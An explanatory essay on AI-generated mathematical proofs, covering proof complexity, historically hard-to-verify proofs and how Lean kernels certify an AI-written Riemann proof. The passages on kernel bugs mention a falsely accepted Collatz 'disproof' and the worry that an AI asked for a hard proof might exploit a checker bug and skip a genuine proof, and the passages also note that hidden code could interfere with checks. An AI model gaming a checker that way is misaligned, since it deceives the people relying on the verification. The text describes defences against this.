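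In first-order logic, no computable limit on proof length holds for all logical truths. The open problem concerns tautologies, a simpler kind of statement built from "and", "or" and "not" that is true whatever the truth of its parts, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Checking a tautology with 100 parts by brute force means going through 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, but often a much shorter proof exists. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether some proof system gives every tautology a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of the tautology's own length. They counted any method as a proof system if a computer can check its proofs quickly, which includes Lean and any stronger system meeting that condition that a person or a machine might invent later.

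Cook and Reckhow showed that this is the same question as whether two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are equal. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could check the length of the route, but researchers needed another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer to show that no shorter route existed.

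One case in which a statement is false is enough to show that it is not a tautology. Nobody knows whether every tautology has a short proof.

Whether NP equals coNP was still an open question in early December 2026. If a computer could quickly solve every problem in NP (that is, if P = NP), it could also quickly solve every problem in coNP by swapping "yes" and "no", so the two classes would be equal. A proof that they differ would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still undecided, according to Eurasia Review. A proof that they are equal would leave P versus NP open, but it would surprise most experts, and neither Aaronson nor the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions such a proof in his account of the autumn's results.

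AI systems did settle several neighbouring problems that autumn. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* that OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October. This was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is a standard NP problem about whether a list of simple conditions has a solution. The new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps for n variables, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

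When the algorithm finds no solution, the record of its run proves that none exists, so such proofs never need to be fully exponential in length. At realistic sizes the saving is negligible. For a million variables, ignoring the constant, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. People also wouldn't learn much from such a proof.

AI has also produced results in the other direction, which show that a task must take many steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. A day later OpenAI proved a lower bound on the number of steps needed to multiply matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than proving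 P ≠ NP. Fortnow still believes that P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

Lower bounds on the length of proofs are harder to prove. According to the entry *Prove any superpolynomial lower bound for AC0[p]-Frege* in a list of open problems, nobody had shown by August 2026 that even AC0[p]-Frege, a fairly restricted proof system, sometimes needs proofs whose length grows faster than every fixed power of the statement's length. Researchers solved the corresponding problem about circuits in 1987.

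If NP and coNP differ, no new concept or axiom will give every tautology a short proof that a computer can check quickly. This would be a much firmer limit than Gödel's, although the tautologies without short proofs might all be ones that nobody wants to understand. If the classes are equal, every tautology has a short proof, but "short" here means only that the proof's length is bounded by a polynomial in the tautology's length, n. A proof of length n¹⁰⁰ would count as short, and even a proof of a few lines can be as opaque as the run of an algorithm.

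### Badly explained, or too long for a lifetime

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says people might fail to understand a machine's proof either because nobody has explained it well enough or because it's so complex that a person couldn't read it in a lifetime. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises his interview. It was one of several, recorded before Alpöge's announcement, in which mathematicians considered a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one could understand.

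If the proof were merely badly explained, Litt expects that many mathematicians would work on understanding it, with help from AI. If a lifetime weren't long enough to understand it, he thinks the proof would make people more confident of something they already strongly believed but wouldn't change a mathematician's life much. In the same set of interviews, Kevin Buzzard imagined a billion-line proof that defines one function after another without ever explaining why. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 35 careers of 80,000 hours each.

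Litt's distinction is useful, but it's hard to tell which kind of proof one has. A billion-line proof would show only that one proof is too long, and Boolos's example shows that a theorem with an unreadably long proof can also have a short one. To establish that a theorem is out of reach, someone would have to rule out every readable proof, including those that use concepts nobody has thought of yet. The Swedish route poses a similar problem. A single short proof is enough to show that a theorem is within reach, as happened when Alpöge's colleagues shortened the Riemann proof, but nothing comparable would show that a theorem is out of reach.

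A long failure to find a clear proof is some evidence that none exists. In the HeadTopics interviews, Terence Tao points out that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, half a century after Appel and Haken's computation. Perhaps it never will have one, or perhaps mathematicians lack the right concept, as someone who knew only first-order logic would lack the concept of the natural numbers.

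Litt took the thought further in a February 2026 essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. Howlett (2026) describes the scenario in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof, and a human mathematician can read any of the books but can't write a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". He told Howlett, "My job wouldn't even change at all", because the job is already to try to understand things.

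This is plausible for mathematicians who enjoy reading, though many would miss being the first to prove something. Readers would also struggle to find the right book, because the library would contain the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, many longer ones and the shortest one possible. Fortnow notes that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. A fast enough method could serve as the library's catalogue for short proofs, but it wouldn't pick out the proof that teaches a reader most.

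## Proofs that people struggled to check before AI

Mathematicians already had proofs that hardly anyone could check, decades before an AI wrote one. Some had too many cases, some were too long, some had too few expert readers, and one used concepts that most readers could not understand. Computers have completely removed some of these difficulties but have barely reduced others.

### The four-colour theorem

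Francis Guthrie suggested in 1852 that four colours are enough for any flat map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It seemed correct for 11 years before somebody found an error, according to Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*. Appel and Haken's proof grew out of Kempe's failed one.

Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. Euler's formula implies that a map with V regions has at most 3V − 6 pairs of neighbours. The average region therefore has at most 6 − 12/V neighbours, which is less than six, so some region R has five or fewer. Kempe left R blank, coloured the rest with four colours and then tried to give R one of those four.

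- If R has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over for it.
- If R has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, start from the red one and follow every path of red and blue regions. If no path reaches the blue neighbour, swap red and blue along these paths, and red becomes free for R. If a path does reach it, that path and R form a ring with the green neighbour on one side and the yellow on the other. No path of green and yellow regions can then join them, so swapping those two colours on the green side frees green.
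- If R has five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps at once. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the first can spoil the second.

Appel and Haken replaced the region with five neighbours by larger arrangements of regions, called configurations. They needed a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be reducible, meaning that a four-colouring of a smaller map always leads to one of the whole map. If such a list exists, there can be no smallest map that needs five colours. Their list had 1,936 configurations, according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025). The largest were surrounded by rings of 14 regions, and there are about 200,000 essentially different ways to colour such a ring. The computer took over a thousand hours to work through them all.

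The controversy arose because no mathematician could check thousands of computer calculations by hand, as GeekWeek's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* (2026) explains. But the part that people were supposed to read was also hard to check. Appel and Haken needed hundreds of pages of diagrams to show that every map contains a configuration from the list. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of this part for a master's thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken corrected. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the whole proof in the 1990s, they soon gave up and decided it would be easier to make their own proof.

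Their proof, published in 1997, has 633 configurations. It uses 32 rules to show that every map contains one of them, where Appel and Haken used more than 300. It still needs a computer, but it is simple enough for others to repeat the check with their own programs. In 2005, 29 years after Appel and Haken's announcement, Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq that covers the reasoning as well as the calculations.

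People can understand the proof's strategy and reuse it, even though nobody can read all the cases. In 2026 a team that includes the computer scientist Mikkel Thorup presented a faster way to colour maps. According to Popular Science, the team found that a map contains many reducible configurations, so a program can start colouring in many places at once. With the new method, a map with ten times as many regions takes about ten times as long to colour, compared with about 100 times as long with the best earlier method.

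### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection, and each has one that undoes it. Finite groups are built from finite simple groups, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

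About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in several hundred articles published mostly between 1955 and 2004. Yu and Jia put its length at around ten thousand journal pages, and other estimates are higher. A specialist could follow almost any one of those pages, but it was hard to know whether together they covered every case.

When Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, the proof still had a gap. It concerned the quasithin groups, a class of fairly small groups that the general methods don't handle. For these, Gorenstein relied on a manuscript of some 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason, who had neither finished nor published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. For two decades,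 mathematicians had used a theorem with a large piece of its proof missing, and most of those who cited it had no practical way to find out.

The theorem turned out to be right, and specialists' trust in it doesn't rest only on checking each page. Aschbacher wrote in 2005 that the proof almost certainly contains errors, but that any particular error is almost certainly easy to repair. If the theorem were badly wrong, it would probably have contradicted another result by now. Still, this confidence depends on people who know the proof well enough to repair it. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began writing a shorter proof, collected in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before its first volume appeared.

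### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), László Fejes Tóth worked out a strategy for a proof and later suggested using computers, and Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998.

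Space has room for infinitely many balls, so they first reduced the problem to a finite one. They gave each ball a score that depends only on the balls near it, and showed that any packing denser than Kepler's would contain a cluster with too high a score. Such a cluster would have to match one of about 5,000 diagrams, and a computer ruled these out one by one. The proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009).

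The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but that they had run out of energy and would never be able to certify all of it. The journal published a shortened version anyway, in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. The editors also adopted a policy that referees of such papers would check the human part in the usual way but would not have to check the computer part line by line.

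Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. It became a large international collaboration and finished in August 2014. The formal proof has about half a million lines, which the software expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps, according to Yu and Jia. An ordinary processor can check the main statement in about five hours, but that statement depends on three further claims that take much more computing to check. While the work was under way, Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors they had corrected in the original proof, none of which invalidated it.

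### The Boolean Pythagorean triples

The longest of the five proofs caused the least trouble. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), has only one colour. Ronald Graham, who had worried about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he would not be able to understand, offered a prize for the answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that it is impossible. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but none of the roughly 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825 works.

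They translated the problem into logic, with one true-or-false variable for each number, where "true" means red. For the triple 3, 4, 5, at least one of the three variables must be true and at least one must be false. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy all such conditions. If there are none, it derives new conditions from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction. If it records these derivations, a much simpler program can check them.

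The search took 800 processor cores about two days, and the record takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues also released a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can rebuild the record. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person would need more than 1,700 years to take in even the certificate.

No one seriously disputed the result, partly because other people could run the check themselves. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes one such check, which used a program that had been formally proved correct. The researchers regenerated the proof as a million separate cases, confirmed in 12 minutes that these cover every possibility, and then checked each case. All of this took nearly 11 years of processor time. The check depended on the problem having been translated into logic correctly, and in 2017 two of the researchers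 formalized that translation too.

The computer settled whether the colouring is possible, but the proof doesn't show why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 9 = 13, for example, d is 2 × 3 × 13 = 78. But for 3 + 125 = 128, d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, because 125 and 128 are powers of small primes. As stated in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε. The second example is one of these triples for ε = 0.4, since 30 to the power 1.4 is about 117, which is less than 128.

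In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They use his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which introduces many new terms and builds on a vast body of his earlier work. Three months later, O'Neil wrote that this was not yet a proof, because an author has to convince other mathematicians rather than leave them to work out what the author means. According to Project LANA (2026), a team that is trying to formalize the theory, many outside experts could not tell what they would have to check.

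In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the proof fails between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The corollary is an inequality between two quantities, which Mochizuki derives using several copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix arranged these copies in a hexagon and found that two routes through it give different answers. One route multiplies a number by the average of 1², 2², and so on up to n², where n grows with a prime number used in the construction, and the other leaves the number unchanged. When n is 5, the average is 11. Allowing for a discrepancy of that size would make the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated as identical some objects that are distinct in his theory.

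A journal whose chief editor is Mochizuki accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. The blog post *Latest on abc* calls this completely unheard of for a major journal when experts publicly maintain that a proof is flawed. The proof compares many versions of a certain structure. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Kirti Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never properly established that there is more than one version, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that there can't be.

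Project LANA includes Hoshi, the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led earlier work in Lean. They have met for week-long sessions since February 2025 and keep getting stuck at the step that Scholze and Stix disputed, which Project LANA calls the "wall". To write the argument in Lean, they have to ask what each word means. For example, Mochizuki says that certain objects are "linked". Project LANA points out that if this means only that the objects have the same structure, the claim adds no information, because any two objects of that type have the same structure. The word therefore needs a more precise definition before anyone can formalize the argument.

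Project LANA's team agrees with Scholze and Stix that the two routes through the hexagon give different results. But it reads Mochizuki's argument as calculating the size of one object in two ways, without going through the hexagon. The argument needs a proof that the two constructions match for some suitable choice of data. The team finds this claim "not manifestly false" but had no proof of it in July 2026. It gave no verdict on the theory. Many members, but not all, think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize.

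Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, maintains that the logic of the disputed step is simple, and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. His group has written an outline of the last part of the step in Lean but considers it too bare to release. Project LANA welcomes the outline but says that it still contains many black boxes, parts that nobody has filled in, and does not overcome the obstacle. Lean accepts a correct deduction from any assumption, so an outline can't settle the dispute while it assumes the disputed claim.

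Kedlaya thinks the inconsistency found in 2018 was only apparent and came from a miscommunication, as he explained in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026). Most of the field disagrees and regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, and few experts will still talk about it.

### Which difficulties a computer removes

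| Result | Announced | Main difficulty | What settled it | Years taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Too many cases | Formal proof, 2005 | 29 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | Too many pages | Two specialists supplied the missing part, 2004 | 21 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Too many cases and pages | Formal proof, 2014 | 16 |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 2016 | Too many cases | Automatic check of the proof file, 2016 | Less than 1 |
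| abc conjecture | 2012 | Unfamiliar concepts, few experts | Nothing by July 2026 | 14 so far |

(The years run until the last serious reason for doubt disappeared. Most mathematicians believed the first three results well before that.)

Computers are well suited to checking large numbers of cases. The triples proof has far more cases than the four-colour proof, yet people accepted it at once, because by 2016 solvers could produce records that independent programs could check. Appel and Haken had no such records for their four-colour proof in 1976.

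Long proofs are harder to check by computer, because somebody first has to translate them into a form the computer can read. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in Bonn, told Spektrum that even a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks to formalize when all its concepts have already been formalized. Gonthier and a team spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early part of the classification of finite simple groups with a proof of 255 pages, and finished in 2012. At that rate the whole classification would take over two centuries, although in those six years the team also formalized a lot of background that later work could reuse.

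AI has changed this. In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the work took 11 days. Kevin Buzzard had planned a five-year project to do the same. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. Its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, roughly 2,100 a page. At the same ratio, the classification would come to about 21 million lines, not much more than Alpöge's original file. It might well need more, since research articles leave out steps that a reference work spells out. A translation in 1983 would also have revealed the gap at once, because it would have stopped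 at the quasithin groups, where there was no finished proof to translate.

A shortage of experts matters less when the author can explain everything. According to Spektrum, nobody else knew the subject well enough to vouch for Scholze's proof when he asked Lean users to check it. Commelin and Topaz led the project, which began in December 2020. The part that worried Scholze passed the check after half a year, and the team finished the rest in July 2022. The programmers did not have to be experts in his field at the start, because Scholze could tell them exactly what each statement meant and why it followed.

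Commelin and Topaz are also on the abc team, so a lack of skill with Lean probably doesn't explain its slower progress. Hoshi, an expert on the theory, spent more than a year explaining it to the team, and said in March 2026 that many members still felt there was an insurmountable wall. A computer can't check a step until somebody has written it down precisely, and it can't supply a concept's meaning when its users have no shared understanding of it. As Topaz told the ZEN Mathematics Center, only mathematicians can say whether the definitions and statements in a formal proof are the right ones.

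Formalization has helped even here, by narrowing a dispute about hundreds of pages to one claim that two groups can discuss. But the dispute narrowed because mathematicians were trying to be precise enough for Lean, before Lean had checked anything.

### Whether a computer proof makes mathematics empirical

Appel and Haken's proof set off a debate among philosophers that still bears on machine proofs. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a traditional proof is convincing, can be put into a formal system, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, so people who believe the theorem rely on evidence from experience, not from logic, that computers work properly. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could accept the theorem only by changing what they meant by a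 proof.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, a genius named Simon, proves many important results in the ordinary way, then starts to announce others whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people may have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

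Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, a new way of checking doesn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and assumed that whoever did them made no mistakes. If that makes a proof empirical, many older proofs were empirical too.

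Detlefsen and Luker seem to have the stronger argument. Trust in a referee rests on experience, just as Tymoczko says trust in a calculation does, and the referee's record is not obviously better. Kempe's mistake, the error that Schmidt found and the missing quasithin groups were all failures in parts of proofs that people had written. Simon's Martians are also worse off than someone with the triples proof, who can have a second program, by a different author, check every step.

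### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it, generalized it and used the result elsewhere without trouble, not because of a chain of logical steps. They were criticizing the formal verification of computer programs. They thought such verifications would be so long and dull that nobody would read or discuss them, and so could never inspire the same confidence.

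The Kepler conjecture is strong evidence against the prediction. Twelve referees spent four years trying to check the proof through the social process and gave up. A formal proof that nobody will ever read in full then removed the remaining doubt. In such cases, people now argue over whether the formal statement is the right one and whether the checking program is sound, and they leave the machine to check the individual steps.

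The paper is more convincing about what else mathematicians gain when they share a proof. Mochizuki's abc papers passed peer review and appeared in a journal, but very few people outside his circle have simplified, extended or used them, and most of the field does not accept the result. Simplification also contributed greatly to checking the four-colour theorem. Gonthier formalized the 1997 proof, which four people had written only because they found the first one too unpleasant to read.

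### Thurston on understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston attributed the four-colour controversy to a wish for understanding. He thought it was wrong to start by asking how mathematicians prove theorems, because that makes theorems look like the product of their work. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics.

Thurston's remark about the four-colour theorem is only partly right as history. Schmidt found a real error, and Robertson and his colleagues gave lingering doubt about the proof as a reason for making a new one. That doubt has since gone, but the wish for understanding remains. GeekWeek quotes Thorup, who has worked on the problem for a decade, as defining "four-color disease" as the belief that such a simple statement must have a simple proof. He guesses that at least a thousand mathematicians have had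 it since 1852, and he had it himself long after the theorem was beyond dispute.

Thurston also compared two periods of his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that took a lot for granted. Within a few years most people had left the subject. Some had been advised to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", which he thought was a pity because many interesting questions remained. Later, when he had new results on three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into lectures, notes and the background others needed to think about such spaces as he did. That field grew, and other people proved theorems in it that he had not.

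This is one mathematician's recollection, and the two subjects may have differed in other ways. The theorems about foliations were correct, and the man who proved them was available to answer questions, but people still left the field because he produced theorems faster than he explained them.

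## How a proof can be certified without anyone reading it

Formal proofs removed the last serious doubts about the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, although nobody read either proof in full. Nobody had to, because checking a formal proof takes no insight. A small program checks every step against a few fixed rules, and people who trust that program only have to read the statement of the theorem.

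### Statements as types, proofs as programs

In most programming languages, each piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and multiplying two pieces of text produces an error. Lean also treats each mathematical statement as a type, whose members are the proofs of that statement. Proving the statement means constructing a member of its type.

A proof that some number has a property consists of a specific number and a proof that this number has the property. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every number has a property is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that this number has the property.

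This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as twice some whole number k. The next two lines state the theorem, and the last two prove it.

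The proof is a program with four inputs: the numbers m and n, a proof hm that m is even, and a proof hn that n is even. By the definition of even, hm consists of a number a and a proof ha that m = 2a, and hn consists of a number b and a proof hb that n = 2b. The program must return a number and a proof that m + n is twice that number. It returns a + b, with a proof based on the rule 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, which Lean's library calls `Nat.mul_add`. Given 6 (where a is 3) and 10 (where b is 5), it returns 8 and a proof that 16 = 2 × 8.

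The kernel checks that the program has the type that the theorem claims. In outline, it does this:

1. It replaces `IsEven` with its definition, so the output must be some number c and a proof that m + n = 2c.
2. The number supplied is a + b, so the proof that comes with it must be a proof of m + n = 2(a + b).
3. It works out what the supplied proof establishes. The library rule gives 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, and substituting with ha and hb gives m + n = 2(a + b).
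4. It compares the two equations. They match, so it accepts the theorem, which later proofs can then cite by name.

If the program returned a × b instead, the second step would require a proof of m + n = 2(a × b). The kernel would reject the program because the supplied proof is of a different equation. This check doesn't require any understanding of what even numbers are or why people care about them.

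### Why only the kernel needs to be trusted

People seldom write out every step of a Lean proof. In the example, `rw` (short for "rewrite") leaves Lean to work out the substitutions. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a large program called the elaborator translates what a person or machine has written, including any shortcuts, into Lean's minimal language. The kernel then checks only the result.

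A mistake in the elaborator can produce a bad proof, but the kernel will reject it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls the elaborator "untrusted by design". Whoever wrote the code doesn't need to be trusted either. Claude may have guessed at half the steps of the Riemann proof, but that doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the worry that one computer is checking another's work by pointing out that an AI model is statistical, while Lean's checker applies its rules literally.

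People still have to trust the rules themselves. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that mathematicians found two remedies within the decade. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms that don't allow such sets, and Russell developed type theory, in which writing one down is a syntax error. Lean uses type theory, although most mathematicians think in terms of set theory.

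Lean's type theory was already known to be free of contradiction if and only if a certain extension of ZFC is. The extension adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets too large for the usual operations to build from smaller ones. Building on this result, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and the extended set theory have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So if Lean proves a false statement about whole numbers without a bug, this set theory proves it too, which few mathematicians expect.

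### When the kernel has a bug

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to de Moura, the kernel was missing a check on one complicated kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a falsehood, and therefore any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

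The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. The false disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Using several kernels therefore gives less protection if some are based on others.

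AI has made bugs in proof checkers a more urgent problem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that powerful models became very good at finding them during 2026, and that people began to wonder whether an AI asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent do this unprompted.

Breitner's solution was a kernel called con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret them all as sets in a way that makes the theorems true (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). No interpretation makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

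This guarantee assumes that the set theory used in the proof is free of contradiction. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The guarantee also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, even though bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. But for con-leche to accept a false theorem, a kernel bug must have let through an invalid proof about con-leche, and con-leche must have a flaw of its own that lets the theorem through.

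Even a correct program can go wrong if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The resulting kernel is called con-ron. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

### Checking the Riemann proof

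Eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard used Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) to explain how to judge AI-written Lean code. People have to check that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these four criteria.

Compiling can be hard at this scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claims until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Alpöge's proof is larger still. The mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a series of checks at MIT on the day of the release:

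| Program | What it checked | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's compiler | All 175,187 modules (files) | Finished at 16:43 UTC with no errors |
| Lean's official kernel | All modules, one by one | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | The full exported proof | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The full exported proof | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All modules, one by one | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |

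(A thread is one of several streams of work that a computer runs at the same time.)

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 separate declarations, or about 7,500 a second.

The exported proof is a file of about 61.6 gigabytes that lists every definition and step in the kernel's minimal language. Lean source code can run other programs while it compiles, so somebody could in theory hide instructions in it that interfere with the check. The export contains no instructions to run and the checkers only read it, so the Lean and Mathlib communities call it inert. It is also easy to compare with other copies. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced a byte-for-byte identical file.

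A valid proof could still prove something other than the intended theorem, because an author can give a trivial statement the name `RiemannHypothesis`. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that gives the official statements with the proofs left blank and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared these statements with what Alpöge's code proves, tracing the names back to their definitions, and found that they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used in the check were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there.

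Another way to cheat is to assume the conclusion. An author can add any statement to Lean as an axiom, and the kernel will accept what follows from it. Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom that the main theorems use, and found only the three standard ones, which ordinary mathematics takes for granted. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets an author pick a member from any nonempty collection, and the third lets an author treat equivalent objects as one.

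The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The con-leche run in the table used a newer version. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof, and dozens of people had compiled the code. The communities declared "full confidence" in it. A Russian news article, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), notes that Sutherland's run of the official kernel on the full export had not finished by November 22, though that kernel had already accepted every module separately.

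Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". This seems right, because a false result would have to get past checkers that different people wrote in different languages, including two that have been proved to accept nothing false. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can also download the export and repeat the con-leche check in minutes.

### Why people must still read the statement

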